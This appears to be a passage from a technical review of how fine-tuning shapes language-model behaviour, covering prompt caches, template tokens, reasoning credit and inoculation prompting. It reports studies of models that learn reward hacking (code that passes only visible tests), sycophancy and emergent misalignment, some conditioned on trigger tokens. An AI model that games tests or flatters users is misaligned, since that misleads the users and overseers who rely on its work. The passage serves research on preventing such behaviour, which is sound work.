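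The last four tasks taught capabilities, including a special format for shipping records and the phonetic transcription of Georgian and Hungarian words. The original model gained little from using the fine-tuned model's cache, apart from some success at transcription. The fine-tuned model kept most of its ability when it used the original model's cache for the prompt.

Loos and Eberle conclude that LoRA may write something like a steering vector into the prompt's representations, which activates a behaviour the original model can already produce. For example, the original model can write German when asked, and after fine-tuning, the representations of an ordinary prompt have much the same effect as that request. The record format appears only in the training data, so the original model has no such behaviour for the cache to activate. This limit comes from ordinary fine-tuning rather than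 the cache itself, since other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry new reasoning abilities.

To locate the change in the prompt, they swapped the cache one token at a time and measured how close the model's predictions came to the fine-tuned model's. In Qwen2.5, swapping the default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.", moved the predictions for several behaviours much closer. Swapping the user's question usually added little. The template tokens after the question, which mark the start of the assistant's answer, produced a further shift, which was especially large for the dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and almost all of its shift for conventions and dispositions came at these template tokens.

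These tokens were identical in every training example and are unrelated to German or bad medical advice. This measure compares predicted probabilities rather than finished answers, but its results match those from exchanging larger parts of the cache.

Loos and Eberle also describe an earlier paper by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), which proposes that emergent misalignment "piggybacks" on the cache to reach questions outside the training domain. When the team replaced misaligned models' cache for everything before the user's question with the original model's, the models gave aligned answers again. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again. Keeping the keys and values at the template tokens close to the original model's during training also reduced unwanted generalisation.

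### Higher learning rates move the behaviour out of the prompt

A fine-tuned model's dependence on its own cache varies with the training method. The table shows how often Qwen2.5, fine-tuned to answer in German, still answered in German when Loos and Eberle gave it the original model's cache for all but the last prompt token.

| Training method | Learning rate | German answers with the original cache |
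|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% |

Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA with a learning rate about eight times higher. Adapter rank made no difference at the lowest LoRA learning rate in the table. At five times that rate, the share of German answers was 10–17% for ranks up to 8 and 65% for rank 512.

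In the opposite exchange, the LoRA model's cache made the original model answer in German 78 to 97% of the time at every learning rate in the table. Higher rates therefore kept the change to the prompt's cache and added another to the way the model writes. But after full fine-tuning at the highest rate, the cache made the original model answer in German only 21% of the time, so the behaviour depended mostly on the weights used to write the answer.

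The pattern for misalignment was less clear. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8% of the time. This fell to at most 2% when they used the original model's prompt cache. But the original model gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time when it used the fine-tuned models' prompt caches, so the misalignment seems to need both the changed prompt representations and the changed weights.

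### Training prompts that resemble the default

If fine-tuning changes the representations of template tokens, its effects should spread most easily between prompts that give those tokens similar activations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes and tests a closely related idea, that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without a system prompt, also influences the model when it plays other characters. If so, training under a prompt close to the default should change the shared persona and affect behaviour everywhere, while training under a more unusual prompt should mainly change behaviour under that prompt.

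They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. The team defined the *narrowness* of a trained behaviour as

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \overline{B}_{\text{other}}$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is how often the behaviour appears under the training prompt and $\overline{B}_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under other prompts that don't ask for it. This is a removal test with many replacement prompts.

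Before training, they also measured how much each system prompt shifted the model's average activations at the last input token from their values without a system prompt. Larger shifts tended to go with narrower trained behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Behaviour trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour trained under some of the unusual prompts appeared mainly under prompts similar to the training one.

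Patching showed that narrow and broad trained behaviours depended on different tokens. Restoring the original activations at the system prompt and the start of the user's turn reduced narrow behaviour most, while restoring them at the tokens that introduce the assistant's answer had the larger effect on broad behaviour. In a Qwen model trained to exploit tests under the helpful-assistant prompt, doing this in a single layer reduced the behaviour from 72% to 46%.

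To test whether distance from the default itself matters, Zhao and colleagues first used ordinary web text to train Qwen to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then trained the unwanted behaviours under the playful prompt. The narrowness of test-exploiting code fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. For goblin mentions, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, even though the first round of training had removed more than 90% of the distance. So distance can't be the only cause. The model could still use the playful prompt as a cue for goblins when the prompt's general effect on the activations had almost disappeared.

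These results can be explained without a persona in any strong sense. Two prompts with similar activations at the same tokens would share much of an update even if the similarity had nothing to do with character. The distance Zhao and colleagues measured may just be a good estimate of that overlap.

They also made a broad behaviour narrow by adding a penalty during training under "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty kept the model's predictions without a system prompt close to their original values. The table shows the results for Llama.

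| Trained behaviour | Penalty | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | No | 60% | 51% |
| Mentioning goblins | Yes | 64% | 6% |
| Exploiting visible tests | No | 88% | 87% |
| Exploiting visible tests | Yes | 87% | 25% |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also made the behaviour much rarer under unrelated system prompts, such as one to play a noir detective. It hardly affected the rate under the training prompt. The model could evidently have tied the behaviour to the system prompt from the start, but ordinary training did not encourage this. The same method made behaviours depend much more on arbitrary triggers in the system prompt. In reinforcement learning, it nearly eliminated reward hacking even under the training prompt, perhaps because the model rarely tried the exploit and so was seldom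 rewarded for it.

### A change at tokens that every prompt contains

The constant-vector and cache results are compatible because an adapter can add a similar direction at almost every token while the answer depends mainly on a few tokens. Wang and colleagues measured what the adapter adds, and Loos and Eberle measured which positions affect the answer. The vector that changed Gemma's attitude to risk acted on the last token before the answer, where the cache exchange also had a large effect on dispositions.

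Credit is likely to accumulate at template tokens. They are the same in every training example, while the questions vary, so the changes that successive examples make there tend to add up. Saxe and colleagues found that pathways shared by many inputs have the same advantage.

A behaviour that depends on the chat template's tokens can look like a general propensity, because the usual removal test deletes the system prompt and changes the subject but leaves those tokens in place. Exchanging the cache extends the test to the template tokens. In Qwen2.5, the German behaviour disappeared after this exchange when the model had been trained with LoRA at a low learning rate, so it depended on representations that are present in every conversation. After full fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the behaviour remained, which is much stronger evidence than the usual test provides of a propensity that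 doesn't depend on the prompt.

In the Spanish example, the template tokens that introduce the assistant's answer come after "You always speak in Spanish." and can attend to it. Their activations probably already favour Spanish, so the prediction error is small and training changes them little. Any change it does make applies to activations altered by the sentence, and may not carry over fully when the developer removes the sentence. If the training prompts had contained no request for Spanish, the error at the start of the answer would have been large and the activations would have been those of an ordinary conversation. Training would then be much more likely to make the template tokens themselves a cue for Spanish.

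## Long prompts competing with reasoning and with stored knowledge

The Spanish sentence is five words long. An AI agent's prompt is usually much longer because it contains the task, the earlier steps and the latest observation. Together these often leave only a few sensible next actions. Developers also train agents to write out their reasoning before they act, so both the prompt and the reasoning can serve as cues for the correct action.

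### Acting with and without reasoning

*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which cue gains influence when Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters are trained in three environments. ALFWorld has text-based household tasks, such as putting a cool tomato in the microwave. ScienceWorld has elementary science experiments, and BFCL tests whether a model calls the right software functions. The supervised training data were successful runs collected with GPT-5.4.

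At intervals during training, they obtained two actions from the model for each prompt. For the *chain-of-thought (CoT) action*, the model wrote its reasoning first. For the *prompt action*, they started the model's answer with the tag that introduces an action, so the model had to act immediately. This removal test takes away the reasoning and keeps the prompt.

Actions chosen with and without reasoning became more accurate on held-out steps at about the same pace, and they matched increasingly often. On unseen tasks, agents that reasoned first did better throughout training, but their lead stayed about the same. When GPT-5.4 compared the two actions in identical situations, its preference for the reasoned one was equally steady. Much of what the models gained from training on reasoning was therefore available to them without reasoning. The reasoning may still have improved, since reasoned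 actions kept their lead while immediate ones got better.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen trace that led to a different action. Later checkpoints stuck to the prompt action more often, which they take as a sign that the prompt increasingly determines the action. But a random trace may not fit the situation, in which case a better agent should ignore it. A trace with one subtle mistake would be a more informative test. Liu and colleagues also note that earlier work on maths and question answering found the opposite effect, where fine-tuning on reasoning made models more sensitive to the trace.

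### Attention share and gradient share

Their proposed cause is the way attention distributes the gradient. When the model predicts an action token at position $t$, an attention head outputs $o_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} v_i$, where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is that token's value vector. A small change in $v_i$ changes the output by $\alpha_{t,i}$ times as much, so the gradient of the action token's loss $L_t$ is

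$$\nabla_{v_i} L_t = \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the head's output $o_t$. This error signal is the same for every token $i$, so each token's share of this gradient equals its share of the attention. While the models predicted actions, prompt tokens received nearly 80% of the attention and therefore nearly 80% of the gradient along this path. The researchers also measured the gradient directly. They summed the size of the action loss's gradient at each token's activations, and prompt tokens accounted for 73 to 85% of the total.

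Part of this share comes from length alone. Suppose a prompt has 900 tokens and the reasoning has 100 (invented numbers). Evenly spread attention would give the prompt 90%. If the prompt gets 80%, each reasoning token receives more than twice as much attention as each prompt token. Liu and colleagues deliberately report totals because they regard length as part of the prompt's advantage. They also argue that the advantage goes beyond length, since more than half of the positions with the highest attention are in the prompt. That doesn't follow if the prompt makes up well over half of all positions.

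The formula also leaves out how training changes the attention weights themselves, through queries and keys. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this part for a single attention head. With $s_{t,i}$ as the attention score before the softmax, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial s_{t,i}} = \alpha_{t,i}\Big(b_i - \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} b_j\Big), \qquad b_i = \delta_t^\top v_i$$

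Here $b_i$ measures how much extra attention to token $i$ would raise the loss, so gradient descent moves attention towards tokens that are more helpful than the current average. If you treat the prompt and the reasoning as two tokens with 80% and 20% of the attention, their gradients are $0.16(b_{\text{prompt}} - b_{\text{reasoning}})$ and its negative. The prompt's larger share therefore gives it no advantage on this path, and attention shifts towards the reasoning if that is the more helpful cue.

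A token's gradient also differs from the credit its pathway receives for other reasons. Training changes value vectors through a matrix $W_V$ that all tokens share, so a gradient arriving through the prompt also changes the value vectors of reasoning tokens. Contributions from different tokens can partly cancel in $W_V$, whereas adding up their sizes counts each one in full. The head's output then passes through later layers, whose weights change too. The activations at reasoning tokens already contain information from the prompt, so the two pathways aren't fully separate.

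If the reasoning ends by naming the action, the model can predict the action tokens almost perfectly, so the prediction error $\delta_t$ is small and the model learns little about the prompt from the action loss. The prompt action might still improve because the model also trains on the reasoning tokens. Learning to write "I should open the fridge" after a given prompt could make the action itself more likely after that prompt.

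### Training on fewer actions

If the action loss strengthens the prompt's pathway, removing some of it should help. Liu and colleagues masked the loss on the action tokens in a random 30% of training examples and kept it on the reasoning. They did the same in reinforcement learning without changing the rewards. The table shows the reinforcement learning scores on task types outside the training set.

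| Environment | 4B, standard | 4B, masked | 8B, standard | 8B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| BFCL | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Scores on familiar task types rose by at most 0.04. After supervised training with masking, the lead of reasoned actions was generally larger in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results in BFCL were mixed. With this training, later checkpoints also no longer became harder to sway with a substituted trace. These results fit the proposed cause.

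The results of varying the amount of masking fit this explanation less well. In supervised training of the 8B model, the ALFWorld score was 0.55 without masking, 0.61 with 10% masked, 0.63 with 30% and 0.60 with 70%. Removing a tenth of the action loss should barely weaken the prompt's pathway, yet it produced most of the gain. Masking may work partly by reducing overfitting in general.

The team also trained models on MATH, MedQA and GPQA, three question sets with short prompts, and agreement between immediate and reasoned answers did not increase during training. This fits an explanation based on prompt length, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A hard maths problem usually has to be worked out, for example, while the next step in a kitchen is often obvious. Padding the prompts of a single task with irrelevant text would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

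### Context as a substitute for stored knowledge

A prompt can also compete with the model's weights. If a training prompt contains the facts needed for the answer, the model can learn to look them up instead of storing them. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, treat context and weights as alternative carriers of information about a task. Let $\tau$ be the task, $W$ the trained weights and $I(W;\tau)$ the information about the task that the weights contain. The least information that still keeps the expected loss at or below $\rho$ with a context of length $k$ is

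$$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho) = \min\, I(W;\tau) \quad \text{such that the expected loss is at most } \rho$$

They prove that this minimum cannot rise as the context gets longer, because a model with a longer context can ignore the extra text and make the same predictions with the same weights. So a longer context may allow the weights to hold less, but the theorem doesn't show that weights trained by gradient descent will hold less.

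In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items, including a new operation called "addiplication", defined as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on questions and answers about them. The models learned much of the news this way, especially in maths and coding. When the news item also appeared earlier in each training conversation, they learned almost nothing that they could use without it. This happened at every model size tested. Park and colleagues call the effect *contextual shadowing* and attribute it to a lack of surprise, since a model that has just read the news can already work out the answer. The effect closely resembles blocking, with the news in the prompt as the established cue.

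### Removing or corrupting the context

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a more graded version. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology, and placed eight sentences before each question. In one condition all eight supported the correct answer, and in another they all came from a different subject. They then tested the models on new questions with supporting sentences, misleading sentences, or none. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters.

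| Fine-tuned on | No context | Supporting context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 85.4% | 36.9% |
| Questions alone | 64.1% | 86.6% | 43.4% |
| Questions with irrelevant sentences | 64.7% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
| Questions with supporting sentences | 58.4% | 89.8% | 28.5% |

Removing irrelevant sentences did no harm, so the drop to 58.4% is not simply a reaction to a shorter or unfamiliar prompt. The drop depended on whether the removed sentences helped with the answer. The model trained with supporting sentences also did worse without context than it had before any fine-tuning. If those sentences had only blocked training from using the model's knowledge, that knowledge would have stayed intact. Training seems to have made the model somewhat less inclined to use what it already knew, although the drop below the original model was smaller at the other four sizes (0.2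 to 2.7 points).

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off with other data and with full fine-tuning. Models trained with supporting documents did better than models trained without them when documents were provided, and worse when they weren't. When the training answers contradicted what a model already knew, training with documents made it memorise the new answers less strongly and retain more of its original knowledge.

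The competition also affects where in the network the update goes. Compared with training on questions alone, adding supporting sentences made the MLP gradients smaller relative to the attention gradients in all 20 combinations of model and subject. Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained three smaller models with supporting sentences, updating only the attention weights or only the MLPs. The attention-only versions scored 6 to 12 points lower than the MLP-only versions when the context was misleading. Without context they scored 2 to 3 points lower, but the difference was statistically significant only in the largest model. Prompts that supply the answer thus seem to train the model's use of the prompt more than its stored knowledge.

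Useful context did not always have this effect. In small models trained from scratch, more worked examples in the prompt increased dependence on those examples for operations on bits and strings. Dependence did not grow for digit-by-digit arithmetic, and for a simple cipher it changed only with the longest prompts. The average gradient during training fell only in the bit and string tasks, which suggests that context displaces stored knowledge when reading the context is the easier solution.

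The same team also pretrained models with up to 750 million parameters on books, using different context lengths. Accuracy on questions without supporting text was highest with a training context of about 2,000 tokens and fell with longer ones. This is weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the test questions were short and the best training length tended to increase with the length of the test texts.

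### When stored knowledge wins

Training can also make a model rely less on its context and more on the knowledge stored in its weights. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested three older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, throughout instruction training to see whether their answers followed a passage that contradicted known facts. On one test, the share of Llama 2's answers that followed the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then declined gradually while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

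They attribute the reversal to a change in which training examples have the largest errors. At first, these are examples where the model needs the passage, so it learns to read passages. Once those errors have shrunk, most of the gradient comes from examples whose passage repeats what the model already knows, and the model can further reduce its errors on these examples by relying on its memory. Performance on questions about capitals still declined when training examples about countries and capitals were removed, so the models had not just memorised conflicting facts.

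These results are compatible with the experiments on supporting sentences. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 85% of the time with supporting sentences and 64% without them, so the context was by far the stronger cue. In Goyal's redundant examples, however, the model could already answer from its weights. As in the two-layer networks discussed earlier, most of the remaining update may go to an established pathway, whether it runs through the prompt or through memory.

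### Context that does not contain the answer

Text in a training prompt can receive credit even if it doesn't help to predict the answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on short passages containing new facts, then asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in its passage, the worse the models recalled it. Putting the preceding text back before the question almost restored the probability of the right answer, even though the researchers had made sure that this text did not contain the answer.

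They trace this to the same attention-weighted updates as in the value-path formula. In their simplified model, a relevant token and an incidental one receive equal attention. One training step with learning rate $\eta = 0.9$ raises the new answer's score to 0.9 when both tokens are present, while a competing old answer scores 0.5. With the relevant token alone, the new answer scores 0.64 and the old one 0.71, so the model goes back to the old answer. The theorem covers only one step and a particular range of learning rates and old associations, so it shows how the dependence can arise, but not how common it is.

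A test that only removes the context would not distinguish this from contextual shadowing, since the model fails to give the new fact in both cases. In Park's experiment, the news already made the answer predictable, so the model had little left to learn. In Zhou's, the model learned the fact but tied it partly to the surrounding text. The Spanish sentence could have both effects, making the answer's language predictable and leading the model to tie the capitals to that sentence.

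Training on each sentence separately slightly improved recall of later facts but damaged recall of the early ones, perhaps because it separated words like "he" from what they referred to. Paraphrasing the passages made recall worse throughout. Adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions from only the last few tokens close to its predictions from the whole passage worked better. It reduced the dependence on context by 45%.

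## Training with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour

In Park and colleagues' experiment, a news item in the prompt kept a model from learning the news. Developers can use the same effect on purpose, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. If the training answers contain an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds a request for that behaviour to every training prompt, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the request out once the model is in use. Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed the technique separately, and both teams published in October 2025. The second team adopted the name for their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, when they learned of the overlap.

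### Learning one habit out of two

The sentence "You always speak in Spanish." from the opening example is an inoculation prompt. To make the training data, Tan and colleagues took a public set of maths word problems, had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions in Spanish and in capitals, and kept only those that a judge model still rated as correct. Every solution had both traits, so the data did not favour learning one without the other. They then tested the model without the sentence, on 100 general chat requests instead of maths problems.

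GPT-4.1 went back to English but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompts requested capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The table gives exact figures from a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 examples and a rank-32 LoRA. It shows how often an answer had one habit without the other, under two system prompts that neither inoculated model had seen in training.

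| Habit requested in training | Capitalised English ("You are a helpful assistant.") | Spanish without capitals (same prompt) | Capitalised English ("Be concise.") | Spanish without capitals (same prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model trained without a request scores low everywhere because it learned both habits together. Requesting capitals worked almost perfectly. Requesting Spanish worked less well. Under the helpful-assistant prompt, 61% of the answers had both habits or neither, and the scores don't distinguish between these cases. Answers with both would mean that the model still used Spanish without the request, while answers with neither would mean that it had learned to use capitals only when the request was present.

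Tan and colleagues report that the Spanish request weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, but they could not identify why. A partial loss of capitals suggests a mixture of a stronger pathway and conditionalization, by the reasoning in the opening section.

Another experiment used a dataset in which half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, with the request only on the Spanish half. The model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time when trained without any request, but reliably answered in French when trained with it. This is an easier case, because the training prompts without a request all had French answers and so trained the tested behaviour directly.

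### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment using three kinds of training answers: insecure code, answers that game a scoring rule, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 give some misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant." in every training prompt almost completely removed this effect, even for the odd tastes. The exact wording mattered in insecure-code training, where "You are malicious." brought the rate of misaligned answers to nearly zero, while "You are evil." reduced it much less.

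With the prompt removed, the inoculated models kept their narrow habits of writing insecure code and preferring unpopular things. If training had tied the whole dataset to the one-sentence prompt, these habits should have gone too. But the coding questions in this test closely resembled the training questions, so they may have served as a second cue. On two less similar sets of coding problems, the models wrote insecure code less often.

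### Hacked tests, agreement and insults

Wichers and colleagues worked with smaller models. They put the request in the user's message because early trials suggested that putting it in the system prompt did more damage to the abilities they wanted to teach. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the habit before training and how well it worked as an inoculation prompt.

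| Model | Habit in the training answers | Example of a request | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Code that passes only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Code that passes only the visible test | The same | None measurable |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | High ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | 0.90 |
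| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user whose answer is always right | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Insulting but persuasive replies on Reddit | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | 0.69 |

In the coding task, each prompt showed one test, and the training answers just returned the value that test expected. A solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four requests in the training prompt, Qwen 2 solved more problems after training than before, even though it was trained only on hacked solutions. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

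For the restaurant reviews, the test data reversed the link between ambiance and rating. The best request recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading data. In the Reddit task, where the training replies averaged 0.362 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1, four of five requests lowered the model's harassment score compared with only adding a safety instruction at test time.

In the sycophancy experiments (sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of the facts), each request mostly suppressed the part of the behaviour that it described. During training, the user always proposed the right answer to a problem about common divisors, and the model praised the user and agreed. Most requests to treat the user as correct made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later. Requests to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement. The method was also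 brittle, since replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made the request much less effective.

### A trait the prompt already predicts

Tan and colleagues argue that a request makes the trait less surprising in its context, so training puts less pressure on the model to change globally. Wichers and colleagues offer the same explanation, giving the example of a model that already hacks tests when asked and so does not need to learn test hacking from the data. This is another case of blocking, in which the request corresponds to the noise in Kamin's experiment and a general propensity for the trait corresponds to the light.

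The best evidence is that the meaning of the prompt matters. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues wrote a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error, and a nearly identical placebo that didn't mention the error. Only the first prevented broad misalignment. They found a similar pattern when training on 6,000 insecure answers that followed a trigger token and 6,000 secure answers that did not. A prompt calling the model malicious helped little, probably because half of the answers contradicted it. A prompt that made the malice depend on "an unusual token", without naming the token, worked well.

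In another experiment, a prompt's meaning came from earlier training. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", and was then trained further on German answers only. When the new training prompts said "You are a helpful assistant.", the model afterwards spoke German even as Bob, but when they said "You are Alice.", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the earlier training on the two names, the same Alice prompt gave no such protection, so its wording alone can't explain the difference. However, the earlier training also taught the model to treat the two names differently, which might by itself keep an update about Alice from affecting Bob.

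The results were less consistent in a version with capitals. "You are Bob." worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice.", which now stood for capitals, worked less well than asking for capitals directly.

Log-probabilities also changed as predicted. Tan and colleagues asked Qwen one-word questions, such as the common word for H2O, under a neutral prompt during training, and tracked the log-probabilities of answers such as "WATER" and "Agua". When the training prompts requested Spanish, the all-capitals English answers became almost certain, while the log-probabilities of the Spanish answers without all capitals soon levelled off. This more sensitive version of the removal test shows that the model learned to use capitals but not Spanish under ordinary prompts. However, it doesn't measure the prediction error on the training prompts, which the explanation is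 about.

The correlations in the table come closer to testing that error. They are at least 0.57 in four of the five cases, but Wichers and colleagues calculated them over all the prompts they tried, including neutral and unrelated ones, so part of each correlation reflects only the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Three of the sycophancy prompts produced a lot of agreement before training and still inoculated badly, while every prompt that produced no extra agreement failed, so the measure is more useful for ruling prompts out than for ranking the rest.

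Some results don't fit this explanation well. In the coding task, none of the requests made the Qwen 2 base model hack tests before training, yet some inoculated it. A base model has had no instruction training, so it may ignore a request at first and learn to follow it during fine-tuning, and the request would then start to shrink the error. A request could also make a hacked solution more likely, but not likely enough to appear in samples. With Mixtral, an example of a hacked solution in the prompt produced no hacking before training but still inoculated the model well.

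In one exception, Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and trained another copy on the lists. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Adding "You really love owls." to the training prompts prevented this increase. So did telling the model to *hate* owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the lists to give weight to the word "owl" rather than to love owls. If so, the prompt has to predict what the model actually learns from the data, which may not be what a developer would describe.

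In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation without relying on a prompt. They trained a LoRA to show the unwanted trait, attached it with its weights frozen while a second LoRA learned the task, and then discarded the first. In one experiment, the training answers were French text in a letter-shifting cipher that Llama 3.1 70B could not write on request. Asking for the cipher in the prompt did not stop the model from learning it, but the frozen adapter did, and the model still learned some French. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection in any of nine experiments, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave less protection than one for the unwanted trait. The frozen adapters also lowered the initial training loss in most of the experiments, as the explanation requires.

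### A model with one transfer parameter

Wichers and colleagues put the explanation into a simple formula. Suppose a judge scores a trait from 0 to 100. Before training, the model scores $T_0$ on ordinary prompts and $T_s$ when the prompt contains the request. The training answers score $T^*$. If training continues until the model matches the data under the request, its score there changes by $T^* - T_s$. Some fraction $k$ of that change carries over to prompts without the request:

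$$k = \frac{\text{change without the request}}{\text{change with the request}}$$

The trained model's score on ordinary prompts is then

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

The table uses invented numbers for an unwanted trait and a wanted one. Both traits start at 10 and score 80 in the training answers. Asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt raises its score to 70 before training and leaves the wanted trait at 10.

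| Training prompt | $k$ | Unwanted trait after training | Wanted trait after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Request for the unwanted trait | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Request for the unwanted trait | 0.2 | 12 | 24 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.2 | 24 | 24 |

In the second row, the unwanted trait ends at $10 + 1 \times (80 - 70) = 20$. In the last row, the irrelevant sentence leaves the full gap of 70 to learn, but only a fifth of the change carries over, so the trait ends at 24. A removal test on the unwanted trait would hardly distinguish these two cases, but one on the wanted trait would, because that trait ends at 80 in the second row and 24 in the last.

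The bracket $T^* - T_s$ corresponds to the prediction error $G$ in the gradient formula, and $k$ corresponds to the kernel $K$. Both teams' explanation covers only the bracket, so it doesn't determine what $k$ should be.

The formula also predicts when inoculation goes wrong. If the request raises the unwanted trait above its level in the data, say to 90, training under the request lowers the trait, which ends at 0 on ordinary prompts when $k$ is 1. If the request also raises the wanted trait, the model learns less of that too. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers written to be both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness also made the original model more empathetic, and the model learned little of either trait when trained under that request. When the answers were playful and brief, a model trained under a request for brevity learned almost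 as much playfulness as it did without the request, but almost no brevity.

They estimated $k$ from eight traits in each of four training runs. It was close to 1 throughout, and a little lower for large changes. In these runs, the remaining update was general, and inoculation worked because the update was small. But the training and test prompts were nearly identical. One ended with "Write a brief response." and the other with "Write a response.", so the word "brief" was almost the only thing the model could tie the behaviour to.

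Removing a whole system prompt is a bigger change. The Spanish sentence doesn't ask for capitals, so in this formula the weaker capitalisation in GPT-4.1 implies a $k$ below 1. The formula also doesn't account for the tests using English text. Capitalisation may transfer less well to English text than between Spanish answers.

### Where the remaining update goes

Riché and colleagues suggest that whatever the model still learns about the trait builds on the frozen adapter and becomes useless once the adapter is removed. If the same happened with a prompt, training would strengthen the link between the prompt and the trait. Wichers and colleagues checked for this by restoring a request for the trait at test time. Under the request, a Qwen 2.5 base model hacked tests more often if it had been inoculated, though this result comes from single runs. The inoculated review model also relied more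 on ambiance when told to. Mixtral, Qwen 2 in the coding task and the sycophancy model showed no significant difference, and the Reddit model was less insulting under the request after inoculation. Evidently, what the model still learns doesn't always strengthen its response to the prompt.

Inoculation may also become less effective with longer training, as it did in preliminary experiments on the coding and Reddit tasks. Wichers and colleagues think that training eventually overrides the model's initial understanding of the request. The one-layer softmax example suggests a simpler reason, because its error never reaches zero and the general feature slowly catches up.

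*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that a fixed prompt can suppress a trait even if the prompt is irrelevant, and Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt or a paraphrase of it can bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that conditionalization is not the whole effect. It tested prompts of three strengths on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of them pretrained on data selected to make them better aligned. After narrow fine-tuning, 6.6 to 7.3% of answers were misaligned without inoculation, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% with the strongest prompt. Prompts that requested the trait also reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

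Some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the model had learned the full misaligned behaviour and only tied it to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have brought all of it back, so a smaller total update is a better explanation. Some protection was lost, though, so part of what the models learned may still have depended on the prompt.

Standard inoculation puts a request for the unwanted trait on every training example, so the data never show how the model should behave without the request. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues studied this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), using six experiments with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that standard inoculation let the unwanted trait appear under unrelated prompts and weakened the wanted trait. Their remedy uses a small set of examples that show only the wanted trait, which made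 up 5% of the data in the main experiments. They gave these examples varied prompts without the request and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. This reduced the unwanted trait in all six experiments and, on average, preserved more of the wanted one.

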